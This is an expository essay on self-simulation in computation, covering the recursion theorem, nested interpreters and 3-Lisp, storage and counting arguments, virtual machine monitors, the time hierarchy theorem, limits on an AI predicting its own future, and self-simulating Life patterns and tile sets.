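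Von Neumann's automaton can do more than reproduce. If the tape describes D together with another machine F, D builds a new D and an F, and gives the new D a copy of the whole tape, so every generation does the same. If a copying error changes only the part of the tape that describes F, the next generation still reproduces but makes a different product. Von Neumann compared this to a nonlethal mutation.

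Durand, Romashchenko and Shen use Kleene's method for sets of tiles that simulate themselves, where a pattern takes the place of a program.

### Whether a system can hold a complete theory of itself

The results so far are about programs and idealised machines. In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) argues that a deterministic physical system can hold a complete theory of itself if it can run any program.

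Svozil numbers all programs and uses the logician Hartley Rogers's version of the recursion theorem. For any program f that always halts and turns program numbers into program numbers, the theorem guarantees some number n such that programs n and f(n) behave identically. Svozil uses the s-m-n theorem to get an f that turns any number y into the number of a program that outputs y on every input. For some n, then, program n behaves like program f(n), which always outputs n. So program n outputs its own number, which is a complete description of it.

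This is the self-printing program again, and it directly proves that some program the system can run describes itself. A computer that runs the program also has a memory, a processor and a power supply, which n doesn't describe. A theory of the whole system has to describe the hardware too, as the recipe does for the network of simplified neurons. The recursion theorem allows this, since we can choose a p that combines its own text with a description of the hardware, but somebody has to supply that description.

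Svozil accepts that obtaining the theory is a separate problem. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* distinguishes between a *passive* self-description, which someone outside gives to the system, and an *active* one, which the system finds by examining itself. A self-printing program has a passive description, because its programmer wrote it in. The paper argues that a system cannot in general find its own description by examining itself.

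A system that tries to learn its own description by observing itself faces two difficulties. First, measuring itself changes what it is measuring. Svozil thinks that classical physics would let us make this disturbance as small as we like, but that quantum mechanics sets a lower limit, because a measurement exchanges at least one quantum of action. Second, no general method can work out a system's rule from its behaviour. *Undecidability everywhere?* explains that an observer would have to watch for at least as long as the longest-running halting program of the relevant length, and no program can calculate that time for every length. The same paper adds that a system that received its description passively could never be sure the description was correct. A self-printing program avoids both difficulties because it works out its text without observing itself, and the recursion theorem guarantees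 that the text is correct.

Even a correct and complete theory would not let the system answer every question about its future. Svozil distinguishes *determinism*, which means that a system's present state and rule fix its next state, from *predictability*, which here means that some method can answer any question about the system's future behaviour. A computer is deterministic, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. If a physical system can run any program, a general method for predicting the system could also determine whether any given program halts on a given input. So no such method exists, even for someone who knows the system's rule and exact state.

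We can still calculate any given future state of a deterministic program, such as its state after a million steps, by running it for that many steps. But we cannot always find out whether the program will ever reach a certain state, because if it has not done so yet, it might still do so later. *Physical unknowables* even argues that a proof of unpredictability requires determinism, since such a proof is about a system that follows formal rules.

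### What the theorem leaves open

The recursion theorem guarantees that e has access to its text, but does not limit how many steps this takes. In TINY, e builds its text in a fixed number of steps, however long its input is. Jones also tested Moss's construction in a language that reads its data one symbol at a time. Even for a small p, e took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to build its text before it read its input. It builds the text even if p never uses it. For example, if p simply outputs d, e builds a copy of its text, ignores it, and then outputs d.

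The theorem also doesn't guarantee that e ever halts. The equation e(d) = p(e, d) holds even when neither side gives an output. Suppose p takes a program and an input d, runs the program on d, and adds one to the result. If e output a number, that number would have to be one greater than itself, which is impossible. The theorem still supplies an e for this p, and that e has access to its own full, correct text, but it doesn't halt on any input.

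## What happens when a program runs its own text

A program that can compute its own text can also pass that text to an interpreter, which then runs a simulated copy of the program, called the guest. Whether the program halts depends on what input it gives the guest and how long it runs the guest. The pseudocode below leaves both choices open. The program's own input is x, and the guest's input is y.

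```
1  if x needs no simulation, output the answer for x and halt
2  me = the full text of this program
3  guest = the starting state of a run of me on the input y
4  repeat until the guest halts or reaches the step limit:
5      guest = the next state of the guest
6      do some other work
7  output a result that depends on the guest
```

Line 2 relies on the recursion theorem, and lines 3 to 5 are an interpreter. In the chess program, x is a position with the word *check*, and y is the same position with *pick* instead. Line 1 picks a move when the word is *pick*, and line 7 corrects the guest's move. The chess program has no step limit and does nothing at line 6.

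### A smaller input

The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by convention. The program computes factorials if line 1 outputs 1 when x is 0, y is x − 1, and line 7 outputs x times the guest's output. On the input 3, the host starts a guest on 2, which starts a guest on 1, which starts a guest on 0. The guest on 0 outputs 1 at line 1 without simulating anything. The guest on 1 then outputs 1, the guest on 2 outputs 2, and the host outputs 6.

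This is ordinary *recursion*, in which a program solves a problem by first solving a smaller case of the same problem. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) explains that the recursion theorem gets its name because a program that has its own text and an interpreter can do recursion. Turing machines can do recursion because they can interpret their own text. Jones adds that this ability isn't obvious, since Turing machines have no instruction for recursion.

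The factorial program halts because its inputs shrink until they reach 0, which line 1 handles directly. If y were x + 1, the inputs would grow forever and the program would never halt. The chain of inputs only has to reach one that line 1 can handle, so a guest's input doesn't have to be numerically smaller. The chess program reaches such an input after one guest.

This may not convince someone who thinks self-simulation is contradictory, because the guest running on input 2 shows what the program would do with a different input, not what it is doing now. Wolpert draws the same distinction and calls the guest's behaviour counterfactual. In the harder cases, the guest has the same text and input as its host.

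### The same input, for a fixed number of steps

It may seem impossible for an interpreter to simulate itself running on its own input. Suppose the interpreter's input contains its own text and an input for the guest, the copy it simulates. If the guest is to have the same input as the host, the guest's input must also contain the text and a further input, which must contain the text and a further input, and so on. Wolpert points out that the whole input would be infinitely long, so no computer could finish the computation.

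The difficulty disappears if the program computes its own text instead of reading it as input. The host and the guest then both take only x as input, for example the number 3. Both runs begin by computing the program's text, which is done by line 2.

Now let y be x, and set the step limit to 1,000. Suppose that writing out the text takes 1,000 steps and that the host needs ten steps to simulate each guest step. The host then reaches line 7 after about 11,000 steps and halts. The guest has used its 1,000 steps to write out its own text and has not begun to simulate anything.

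The program (the host) halts for any fixed limit on the number of steps it simulates, but its simulated copy (the guest) never finishes within that limit. If each guest step takes at least one host step, the host always runs for more steps than the limit. The guest would need exactly as many steps as the host to finish, so the limit always cuts it off. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it makes both runs longer.

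### The same input, until the guest halts

If we remove the limit, so that the host waits for the guest to halt before outputting anything, the program never halts. We can prove this by counting steps, assuming that the program is deterministic and that every guest step takes at least one host step.

1. Suppose the host halts on x after N steps.
2. The guest has the same text and the same input, so it also halts after N steps.
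3. The host waits for the guest to halt, so it spends at least N steps on the guest.
4. The host also spends at least one step on writing out its text.
5. So the host takes at least N + 1 steps, which contradicts the first line.

The guest does not halt either, so the simulation is accurate. The host just never gets an answer from it.

Jones includes a version of this program among his test cases for the recursion theorem. If p is an interpreter, the theorem's equation e(d) = p(e, d) becomes e(d) = e(d), which is true whatever e does, even if it outputs 5. Jones reports that his construction produces a program that loops forever, as expected from the step count.

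A host cannot halt on its own text and input if it carries out every guest step. This assumption is necessary, because a host that takes shortcuts can halt. Suppose the host first passes its text to an optimiser, a program that replaces other programs with faster ones that give the same outputs. If the optimiser replaces the text with the instruction "output 5", the host runs that instruction and outputs 5. The replacement is then correct, since the original program does output 5.

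### One more than its own answer

A program that runs its own text on its own input and adds one to the result never halts. If it did, its output would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible, so shortcuts do not help. Each run needs the result of another simulated run before it can do the addition at line 7, so no run ever reaches that line.

*Foundations of Complexity Lesson 7* (2002), a blog post, gives the example of a computer virus meant to change the behaviour of every program it attacks. By the recursion theorem, any such virus leaves the behaviour of some program unchanged. For example, a virus that adds one to each program's answer doesn't change the behaviour of a program that never halts, because that program has no answer.

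The theory stays consistent because programs can run forever. Some simple languages allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, so every program in them halts. If such a language had an interpreter for itself, someone could use it to write a program that adds one to its own answer. That program would have to halt with an answer equal to itself plus one, which is impossible, so the language cannot have one. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* describes a language of this kind, called FOR, that cannot interpret itself.

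### Alternating between the guest and other work

The host can also avoid waiting. Suppose it gives its guest the same input, sets no limit, and runs forever. Each time it updates the guest, it does some other work at line 6, such as checking whether the next number is prime.

As *Self reference* points out, a Turing machine does not start with its own description on its tape, so it has to spend the first part of its run obtaining it. Let this take 1,000 steps. After that, in every ten host steps, let eight carry out one guest step and two do the other work. The slowdown is therefore 10. After 1,000,000 host steps, the nested runs have got this far:

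| Run | Steps taken | What it is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 1,000,000 | Simulating guest 1 and testing numbers |
| Guest 1 | 99,900 | Simulating guest 2 and testing numbers |
| Guest 2 | 9,890 | Simulating guest 3 and testing numbers |
| Guest 3 | 889 | Writing out its text |

Subtracting 1,000 from each number and dividing the result by 10 gives the number below it. Guest 3 has not finished writing out its text, so there is no guest 4 yet. Guest 4 will complete its first step at host step 1,121,000, and guest 5 will complete its first at host step 11,211,000. Each new level takes about ten times as long to appear as the one before.

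The number of levels is therefore finite at every moment, although it has no upper limit over an endless run. The host is always ahead of guest 1, because guest 1 takes only one step for every ten the host takes. Guest 1 is now in the state the host was in after 99,900 steps.

If the host runs forever, guest 1 eventually repeats every step the host takes, and so does every guest after it. Guest 1 carries out step n of the run when the host has taken 1,000 + 10n steps. For example, it reaches the state in the table, with all its nested runs, at host step 10,001,000.

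Besides simulating itself, the host tests numbers. By step 1,000,000, it has used 199,800 steps for these tests, and Guest 1 has used 19,780 steps for the same tests in the same order. Guest 1 does all of the host's further work, only later, which contradicts the surplus argument's claim that the guest must lack that work.

All of this requires memory that can keep growing, since a finite memory would eventually run out of room for the nested runs.

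### The answer to the regress argument

In the example, the series of nested guests always has a last member. Guest 3's text includes an instruction to simulate itself, but guest 3 has not reached that instruction yet. The regress argument, which concludes that the series has no last member, assumes that every guest is already carrying out the instruction because every guest will eventually do so.

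The computation required does not add up to infinity either, although Neukart and colleagues argue that each simulated computer needs the resources to simulate itself and its universe, over and over again. The host updates only guest 1 directly. Guest 2's steps are part of what guest 1 does, so the eight host steps that carry out one step of guest 1 also carry out any progress that guest 2 makes. The host therefore spends the same share of its time on simulation however many levels there are.

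The regress argument does succeed against stricter kinds of self-simulation. If every run has to wait for its guest to finish, no run can finish unless some guest stops simulating, for example because of a coin toss. The argument also succeeds if the guest has to match the host's state at every moment. Neukart and colleagues require a correct representation of the computer's internal state at any given time. A guest that met this requirement would contain its own guest whenever the host did, and so would every guest inside it, without end.

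Wolpert answers the regress argument in the same way, with a delay between the moment a computer simulates and the moment it finishes the simulation. He also proves that the delay is unavoidable. Suppose that by one o'clock a computer's memory contains a record of the state that the computer and its surroundings will be in at one o'clock. At one o'clock the memory must then describe both the surroundings and itself. That description is longer than the memory alone, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. If the computer finishes at ten past one instead, there is no contradiction, because its memory then describes the shorter memory it had at one o'clock.

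The proof uses the same idea as the storage argument but reaches a weaker conclusion. It shows that a computer cannot have a complete record of its present state, though it does not rule out a complete record of a past state.

Wolpert also describes an endless process, which he calls greedy nested self-simulation. The computer works out the state of itself and its surroundings at one moment and finishes at a later moment. It then works out the state at that later moment, and so on, skipping the moments in between. It leaves its old memory in place, adds a note of its other internal settings, and computes only what the surroundings have done since, so it doesn't recompute its own past. This is closer to recording itself than to simulating itself, whereas Guest 1 in the example above actually repeats the host's steps.

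### Interpreters in their own language, and 3-Lisp

The examples so far have one host and a growing chain of guests below it. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language in which the chain extends upward, so every interpreter has another interpreter running it.

Smith started from the *meta-circular interpreter*, an interpreter for a language that is itself written in that language. Something has to run such an interpreter, normally a program in another language, such as the machine's own code. In Smith's language, 3-Lisp, it is another copy of the same interpreter. Wand and Friedman, in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, describe the result as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below.

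des Rivières (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, numbers the levels. The user's program runs at level 0. The interpreter at level 1 runs it, a copy of that interpreter at level 2 runs level 1, and so on without end. All these interpreters have the same text, but each has its own state.

The tower lets a program examine and change how it is running. The interpreter at level 1 keeps a record of the values of the program's variables and what the program has to do next. A 3-Lisp program can send some of its own code up to level 1, where that code can read and change this record. In an example from des Rivières, a short procedure called QUIT receives the record but returns a result instead of continuing the program. This ends the level 1 interpreter, and the next prompt on the user's screen comes from level 2. Running QUIT again ends level 2. The user can also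 start new levels and give them any numbers they like.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, so 3-Lisp has to get the same effect with finitely many. des Rivières observed that almost all the levels would do nothing new. He calls a level "boring" if the only text it ever processes is the standard text of the interpreter. An ordinary program sends no code upwards, so every level above level 1 is boring. If the program sends code to level 1, level 2 has to process that code, and only the levels above 2 are boring. The number of the highest level that isn't boring is the program's *degree of introspection*.

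Suppose an ordinary implementation, in machine code for example, can run any program of degree 1. To run a program of degree 2, it runs one real copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter, and that copy runs the program. A program of degree 3 needs two copies. Usually nobody can tell a program's degree without running it, so the simplest method is to start by assuming degree 1. If the program turns out to need another level, the implementation restarts it with one more copy of the interpreter. This method finishes for any program that has a finite degree and would itself finish. In an earlier draft of the paper, des Rivières (1983) compared the infinite tower with recursion, which also seems to threaten infinite regress. Nobody expects a recursive program to halt if it calls itself forever, and he thought it reasonable to treat a program of infinite degree the same way.

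Starting again wastes work, so des Rivières proposed creating levels in the middle of a run. Because the activity at each level is closely related to the activity at the level below, the implementation can work out what state the next interpreter would be in if it had been running from the start, and continue from there. It can also remove a level when that level becomes boring again, which matters because each level typically slows the program by orders of magnitude.

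It is harder to know when removing a level is safe. A program may have changed something at a higher level that only takes effect later, which des Rivières compared to a time bomb. He thought it would generally be very difficult to tell whether any level contains one, but that reasonable assumptions about 3-Lisp got around most of the problem, as long as the implementation could restore a level as soon as it became interesting.

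In 3-Lisp, the infinite tower is a specification, and only a few of its levels ever exist. The implementation is correct if it gives the user the same results as a tower with any sufficiently large number of real levels. The self-description is also incomplete. Des Rivières notes that the interpreter's text describes how 3-Lisp looks up variables and decides what to do next when there are no errors, but not how it handles errors, stores data, or communicates with a keyboard and screen. Built-in operations do these things, and a program that examines its interpreter cannot see inside them.

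### What it costs

The example with nested guests assumed 1,000 steps for writing out the text and a tenfold slowdown. Jones investigated how long programs built by Kleene's method and by Moss's variant of it actually take to run.

In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss introduced a language whose instructions and data are both strings over the same alphabet. Jones found that Moss's construction needs 20,000 to 40,000 steps for a small program in this language, and that Kleene's construction takes about twice as long. Much of the time went on reading several versions of the program one symbol at a time. When Jones changed the language so that copying a string took a single step, Moss's construction ran about twice as fast.

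The extra time depends as much on the language as on the method, and TINY avoids the slow reading of symbols. Jones reports that Guillaume Bonfante, one of TINY's designers, added an optimiser that detects instructions whose results the program never uses, so a program that ignored its own text no longer spent time producing it.

The slowdown also depends on the language. Some simple languages allow a fixed slowdown, as in the example. In many others, including Lisp-like ones, the slowdown depends on the program but not on the input. But Turing's original universal machine keeps the guest's instructions and data on a single tape, so it moves back and forth between them for every guest step. In the worst case, it takes more steps than the guest's running time multiplied by the size of the guest's data. If a host like this simulated itself, the slowdown would grow with its data, though Guest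 1 would still reach every step.

Nesting causes much larger slowdowns. In 1989 Jones and three colleagues used Kleene's method to compute factorials in the way described above, with each run interpreting the program's text on a smaller number. The running time grew exponentially with the number, not in proportion to it as they had expected, because computing the factorial of n made the interpreter interpret itself n levels deep. If each level slows execution tenfold, a step of the first guest takes 10 host steps, a step of the guest inside it takes 100, and a step at the third level takes 1,000. For the factorial of 20, each step of the innermost run would take 10^20 host steps.

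They solved this by adding to their language a symbol that stands for the text of the running program and an instruction to run a given program on a given input. Because an interpreter was already running every program in this language, it always had the text available. When a program used the instruction to run another program, the interpreter called itself on the new text. Like the removal of boring levels in 3-Lisp, this avoids having one interpreter interpret another when both would do the same thing. The time to compute a factorial then grew in proportion to the number, as they had first expected. But every program in the language now has to run through an interpreter, which is slow even for programs that never use their own text. Jones called the solution "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)".

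Specialisation can also reduce the slowdown from interpretation. A specialiser builds a program's text into an interpreter, producing a new program that behaves like the original. For a simple Lisp-like language, Jones reports that a good enough specialiser can make this new program at least as fast as the original.

He also suggested an interpreter that first translates its guest into the interpreter's own language and then jumps to the translated instructions. Each level of nesting would add a fixed translation time for each program instead of multiplying the running time. This would suit the factorial program, which needs only its guest's answer, but not directly a host that alternates between its guest and other work, because after the jump the computer carries out only the guest's instructions until the guest finishes.

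## Memory and speed limits on finite machines

A host that alternates between running its guest and testing numbers needs more memory each time another guest appears, but a real machine has a fixed amount. So there is still no answer to the storage argument, that no system can hold a copy of all its own data and also hold anything else. Maloney thought this was obvious, and a simple counting argument proves it for some machines.

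### Counting codes

Suppose a machine has 8 bits of memory. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the machine has 2^8 = 256 possible states. It keeps 1 bit for other work, such as controlling a lamp. The other 7 bits are the guest's *register*, the part of the host's memory that records the guest's state. The register can hold 2^7 = 128 different values, and each value can stand for only one guest state. If the guest is the same machine as the host, it also has 256 possible states, so the register cannot represent at least 128 of them.

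A machine with n bits that reserves k of them for other work has 2^(n−k) codes for 2^n guest states. Every reserved bit halves the number of codes. Even if a machine with a billion bits reserves only ten, fewer than one guest state in a thousand has a code.

Compression doesn't help. It shortens some strings and lengthens others, but under any encoding there are fewer codes than guest states. If the machine gave up the lamp and used all 8 bits for the register, each guest state would have exactly one code, but the host would have no memory left for anything else.

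The storage argument is therefore correct for a finite machine if the guest must be able to take on every state the host can.

But most runs use only a few of a machine's states. The countdown from 3, for example, uses ten. Perhaps a machine could host its own run by encoding only the states that run uses.

### One endless run

A deterministic machine with 256 states that never halts must return to an earlier state within 256 steps. Each state always leads to the same next state, so the machine then repeats itself forever. Call the repeating part the *cycle*, and suppose it contains L different states. Suppose also that the guest must go through the same endless run as the host, though possibly at a different speed.

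1. The guest eventually enters the cycle too, and goes through all L of its states.
2. Each of these guest states needs a register content of its own, so at least L different contents appear while the host is on its cycle.
3. The host has only L states on its cycle, and the register has one content in each, so at most L different contents appear.
4. So exactly L contents appear, each in only one of the host's L states.
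5. So anyone who knows what is in the register can work out the rest of the host's state.

The host can have working parts outside the register, but on its cycle they never hold any information that the register lacks.

For example, a machine could have a three-bit counter that goes from 0 to 7 and starts again, and a lamp that is on whenever the number is odd. The machine has four bits, and its cycle has eight states. The counter is the guest's register. Reading the counter at every third step, multiplying by 3, and taking the remainder after dividing by 8 gives the guest's number.

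| Host step | Counter | Host's lamp | Guest's number | Guest's lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 3 | 3 | on | 1 | on |
| 6 | 6 | off | 2 | off |
| 9 | 1 | on | 3 | on |
| 12 | 4 | off | 4 | off |
| 15 | 7 | on | 5 | on |
| 18 | 2 | off | 6 | off |
| 21 | 5 | on | 7 | on |

The guest goes through the host's whole cycle, including the lamp, at a third of the speed, even though its register has only three of the host's four bits. Three bits are enough because the counter determines the lamp's state. If the lamp instead changed each time the counter returned to 0, the cycle would have sixteen states, too many for three bits to encode. A slowdown of two would not work, because reading the counter at every second step would give only 0, 2, 4 and 6, and half of the guest's states would be missing.

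This limit applies only after a machine enters its cycle, which can take a very long time. In the earlier example with a tenfold slowdown, suppose the host and each nested guest need one megabyte of memory, including the memory for testing numbers. A machine that had run a trillion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10^29 steps, reached guest 27 and used 28 megabytes.

The storage argument does not rule this out, because guest 1 holds the data that the host had at an earlier step, when there were fewer guests and the host was using less memory, rather than the host's present data. Wolpert's proof that a universe can simulate itself also needs a memory that can grow. Wolpert's example is a laptop whose memory is finite at every moment but can be extended by any finite amount, any number of times.

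### A map of England in England

The counting arguments assume that the machine has finitely many states. An infinite system can contain a complete copy of itself and still have room for other things.

In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, an essay from around 1900, the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined someone leveling a patch of ground in England and drawing a perfect map of England on it. The map has to show every mark on the surface of England, natural or artificial, so it has to show itself. The map within the map must do the same, and so on. If any map had no smaller map inside it, the mapmaker would have failed. Royce accepted that nobody could physically make such a map, and that it would need space that can be divided without end. But he did not think the idea was mysterious, because the infinite series of maps follows from the plan, and the maps would cluster around a point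 whose position we could work out.

Royce pointed out that someone who draws the maps one after another never finishes, but that we can describe them all at once by stating that part of England perfectly maps the whole. He compared this with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite system. A system is *infinite* if its members pair off one to one with the members of a proper part of it, meaning a part that leaves something out. Otherwise it is *finite*. The whole numbers are infinite by this definition because each number pairs off with its double, and the doubles leave out the odd numbers.

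A computer with an endless row of memory cells could use the same pairing. Cell 2 would hold the same symbol as cell 1, cell 4 the same as cell 2, cell 6 the same as cell 3, and so on. The even cells would then be a complete copy of the whole memory, including the copy itself, and the odd cells could hold anything. The storage argument relies on a full copy plus further data always exceeding what the system holds, which is true only of finite amounts of data.

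Keeping the copy up to date is harder. If the computer changes cell 1, it also has to change cells 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on in the same step. A Turing machine changes at most one cell on each of its tapes per step, so the copy would become wrong as soon as cell 1 changed. So even with infinite memory, an ordinary computer can only simulate itself with a delay.

### Virtual machines

Since the 1960s, engineers have built computers that can host copies of themselves. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer that behaves like the real one it runs on, so an operating system can run inside it as if it were the only one using the hardware. A *virtual machine monitor* is the program that provides the virtual machine. In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg defined what a monitor must do and proved which computers can run one.

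Their monitor must let the hardware carry out most of the guest's instructions directly, which excludes ordinary interpreters. It must also stop the guest from using memory that the monitor has not allocated to it. Programs must behave in the virtual machine as they would on the real one, except that they may take longer and have fewer resources, such as less memory.

The computers they considered have two modes. The monitor runs in supervisor mode, where every instruction is available, and the guest runs in user mode. An instruction is *sensitive* if it changes the mode or the memory limits, or if its effect depends on the mode or on where the program is in memory. A guest that carried out such an instruction directly might get the wrong result or escape the monitor's control. An instruction is *privileged* if it *traps* in user mode, which means that the hardware saves the guest's place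 and hands control to the monitor.

Popek and Goldberg proved that a monitor is possible if every sensitive instruction is also privileged. The monitor then gets control whenever the guest tries to execute a sensitive instruction. It simulates the effect the instruction would have had on the real machine, then lets the guest continue.

The PDP-10, a computer of the time, failed this test because one of its instructions switched the machine to user mode without trapping. It could still run a slower *hybrid* monitor, which interprets every instruction the guest runs in its simulated supervisor mode. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an instruction whose effect depends on its location in memory does no harm if the monitor can leave the guest's programs in their usual locations.

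In Popek and Goldberg's proof, the monitor occupies the first k memory locations, and the guest's location i is the host's location i + k. If the host has q locations, the guest can have at most q − k. They treat the guest as a smaller version of the real machine, so the virtual machine doesn't conflict with the counting argument. Their test for whether the two machines behave alike has the same form as the earlier definition of simulation. Popek and Goldberg compare the machines when they halt, not after a fixed number of steps, because the monitor may take many steps to carry out one guest instruction.

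They also proved that a computer can host itself repeatedly if it can run a monitor that does not depend on timing. Such a monitor works the same in a virtual machine as on the hardware, so it can run a copy of itself, which can run another copy, until the memory runs out. Suppose a computer has 16 gigabytes of memory and its monitor uses half a gigabyte. The first virtual machine has 15.5 gigabytes, the second has 15, and the 32nd monitor fills the last half gigabyte.

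Because of the two exceptions, the virtual machine does not have "the same run" as the real one. It falls behind, so the two are not in the same state at the same moment, and it has less memory, so it cannot go through all the same states. For some programs it also does not compute "the same input-output function", since a program that measures time or needs the missing memory may give a different output. But the monitor can have the same text at every level. It runs itself in a smaller memory each time, much as the factorial program ran itself on a smaller number.

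### How fast one program can run another

A guest that fits in memory may still be too slow to be useful. The slowdown depends partly on how many tapes the host has. A universal Turing machine has a fixed number of tapes, but its guests may have more. A host with one tape can need about n² steps to carry out n guest steps. Hennie and Stearns proved in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966) that a host with two tapes needs only about n log n steps.

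Their host stores all the guest's tapes side by side on one of its two tapes and uses the other for copying. It moves the data so that the symbols the guest is about to read are always in the same column. The host divides the tape on either side of this column into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more columns, each with spare room, so that it usually moves only the nearest symbols. Moving everything at each step could again take about n² steps.

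A rearrangement that reaches the i-th block takes at most about 2^i steps, but the host needs one at most about n/2^i times, up to a constant factor. So the rearrangements for each block size take about n steps in total. Only about log n sizes are used, so all the rearrangements together take about n log n steps. For a million guest steps, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20. According to *Time and Space Hierarchy Theorems*, a set of lecture notes, the host's memory use is also at most proportional to the guest's.

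### The time hierarchy theorem

The time needed to simulate a program helps to show how much more programs can do with more time. Let f(n) and g(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n, where g grows faster than f log f, meaning that f(n) log f(n) divided by g(n) tends to zero. The *time hierarchy theorem*, as stated by Bun (2023) in *Hierarchy Theorems, Padding, Ladner's Theorem*, shows that some yes-or-no problem can be solved within a constant multiple of g(n), but not within any constant multiple of f(n). For example, programs can solve more problems with a time limit of n³ than with one of n².

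The proof uses a program D that reads its input x as the text of a program and runs that program on x. D stops the simulation once D has taken g(n) steps, where n is the length of x. It outputs 0 if the simulated program has output 1, and 1 otherwise, so whenever the simulation finishes, D's output differs from the simulated program's. D runs in at most g(n) steps, up to a constant factor.

Suppose that some program M gives the same answers as D within f steps. D can simulate M on M's own text in about f log f steps. This is less than g if the text is long enough, and we can lengthen the text by adding characters that do nothing. D then finishes the simulation and outputs the opposite of M's answer, which contradicts the assumption that M and D give the same answers.

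Both limits must be *time-constructible*, meaning that a program can compute the limit within the time it allows, up to a constant factor. Ordinary limits such as n² and n³ meet this condition. Bun points out that the theorem can fail badly without this condition. For some strange limits f, programs allowed 2^f steps can solve no more problems than programs allowed f steps.

The theorem rules out a general method for predicting programs quickly. Suppose a method could take any program with the limit g and find its output within f. Applied to D, it would answer D's problem within f, which is impossible. So a method that works for every program with a given time limit cannot itself have a much lower limit. (AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers only programs that take at most t steps per cycle, and needs far more than t steps itself.)

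Wolpert proved a related result about physical computers in an earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*. No computer can correctly predict any aspect of the future of every physical system before it happens. Such a computer would have to process information faster than the universe that contains it.

The time hierarchy theorem still allows speedups by a constant factor, which are always possible in theory. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), Hartmanis and Stearns proved that multiplying a time limit by a constant does not change which sequences machines can compute within it. A machine with more complicated parts can do several of the original machine's steps in one.

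The theorem only rules out a shortcut that works for every program, and much larger savings are possible for particular programs. An interpreter needs more than three million steps to run the countdown from one million, but anyone who understands the program knows that the output is 0.

### Can an AI simulate its own future in advance?

Some people argue that an AI cannot simulate any future that contains itself, or another AI of comparable intelligence, because it would have to simulate that AI faster than real time.

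When a system simulates all of itself exactly, step by step, the simulation can never get ahead of the system, because each simulated step takes at least one real step. Simulating the rest of the world as well would slow the simulation further.

Spare hardware does not change this. Suppose an AI uses 1% of its computer and runs 99 copies of itself on the rest. It gets 99 copies at normal speed, not one copy at 99 times normal speed. The AI could have the copies try different approaches to a problem and choose the best, but it could not use them to see its own future.

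Spare hardware does help if the AI runs more slowly than its computer could run it. If the AI takes one step for every hundred the computer could take, the computer could also run a copy of the AI at, say, fifty times the AI's speed. But this copy does not include the fast simulation. If the AI will read the simulation's results and act on them, an accurate copy must do the same, so it needs its own fast simulation.

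A rough simulation can easily run faster than real time. People do this when they spend a few seconds imagining the next day, including what they will do. An AI could also predict, without simulating every step of a task, that it will finish by noon. But it is hard to know whether the details the AI left out matter, which is especially important if people will rely on the prediction for a serious decision.

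The claim about other AIs is too strong, because two AIs of comparable intelligence may need very different amounts of computation. An AI whose computer can run a thousand times as many steps per day as another AI uses may be able to simulate that AI exactly and in advance, if it has the other AI's program, current state and future inputs. If both use the same number of steps, the first AI needs a shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no shortcut works for every program, but it is about how running time grows as inputs get longer, so it does not rule out a shortcut for a particular AI on a particular day.

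## Patterns and worlds that simulate themselves

A real machine has limited memory for the programs it simulates, but a pattern on an infinite grid always has room to spread. The best-known example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Every cell is on or off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. Otherwise the cell is off at the next step.

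### Life inside Life

In 2006 Brice Due completed the *OTCA metapixel*, a block of 2,048 by 2,048 Life cells that behaves like a single Life cell. Neighbouring blocks signal each other using small moving patterns, so each block can count how many of its eight neighbours are on. Every 35,328 steps, each block takes the state that Conway's rule requires. A grid of metapixels is therefore a host that runs Life as its guest, 35,328 times slower.

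Each block has about 4.2 million cells, so one update of one guest cell takes about 148 billion updates of host cells. The guest can also contain metapixels. A cell at the second level is about 4.2 million host cells wide and takes about 1.25 billion host steps to update.

Some of this slowdown is unavoidable because nothing in Life travels faster than one cell per step. A signal moving at full speed in the guest has to cross 2,048 host cells for every guest step, so a block this wide needs at least 2,048 host steps per guest step. Due's block takes about 17 times as many.

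The host and the guest follow the same rule, which serves as the program text here, but they start from different patterns. The host starts with a grid of metapixels, and the guest starts with whatever pattern someone has stored in them. The host also produces a display for the viewer, like the lamp on the four-bit machine. When a guest cell is on, its block fills with streams of moving patterns, so anyone who zooms out sees a bright square.

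Due had to design his block in detail. There is also a general method, which uses the idea behind the recursion theorem instead.

### Tiles that check their own program

In *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications*, a *tile* is a unit square with a colour on each side. A *tile set* is a finite list of tiles, with an unlimited supply of each. A *tiling* covers the whole plane with unrotated tiles from the set so that touching sides have the same colour. Although nothing in a tiling moves or changes, one tile set can simulate another if blocks of its tiles behave like the other set's single tiles.

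Choose a whole number N greater than 1, the *zoom factor*, and consider blocks of N by N tiles. The N colours along one side of a block together act as a single colour. The host tile set simulates the guest tile set if we can assign a block of host tiles to each guest tile so that:

- different guest tiles have different blocks;
- two blocks fit together exactly when their guest tiles do;
- every tiling with host tiles divides into these blocks, in only one way.

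The last condition rules out a trivial case. Suppose the only tile is white on all four sides. Any block of white tiles looks like a large white tile, but we could draw the lines between blocks anywhere, so this tile set does not simulate itself.

A tile set that simulates itself can never produce a repeating pattern. Suppose that shifting a tiling by some distance left it unchanged. The shift would have to move blocks onto blocks, so the distance would be a multiple of the block width, N. Replacing each block with the tile it stands for would give another tiling with the same tile set, which repeats after 1/N of the distance. That shorter distance must also be a multiple of N. Repeating the argument shows that the original distance would have to be divisible by every power of N, which is true only of zero.

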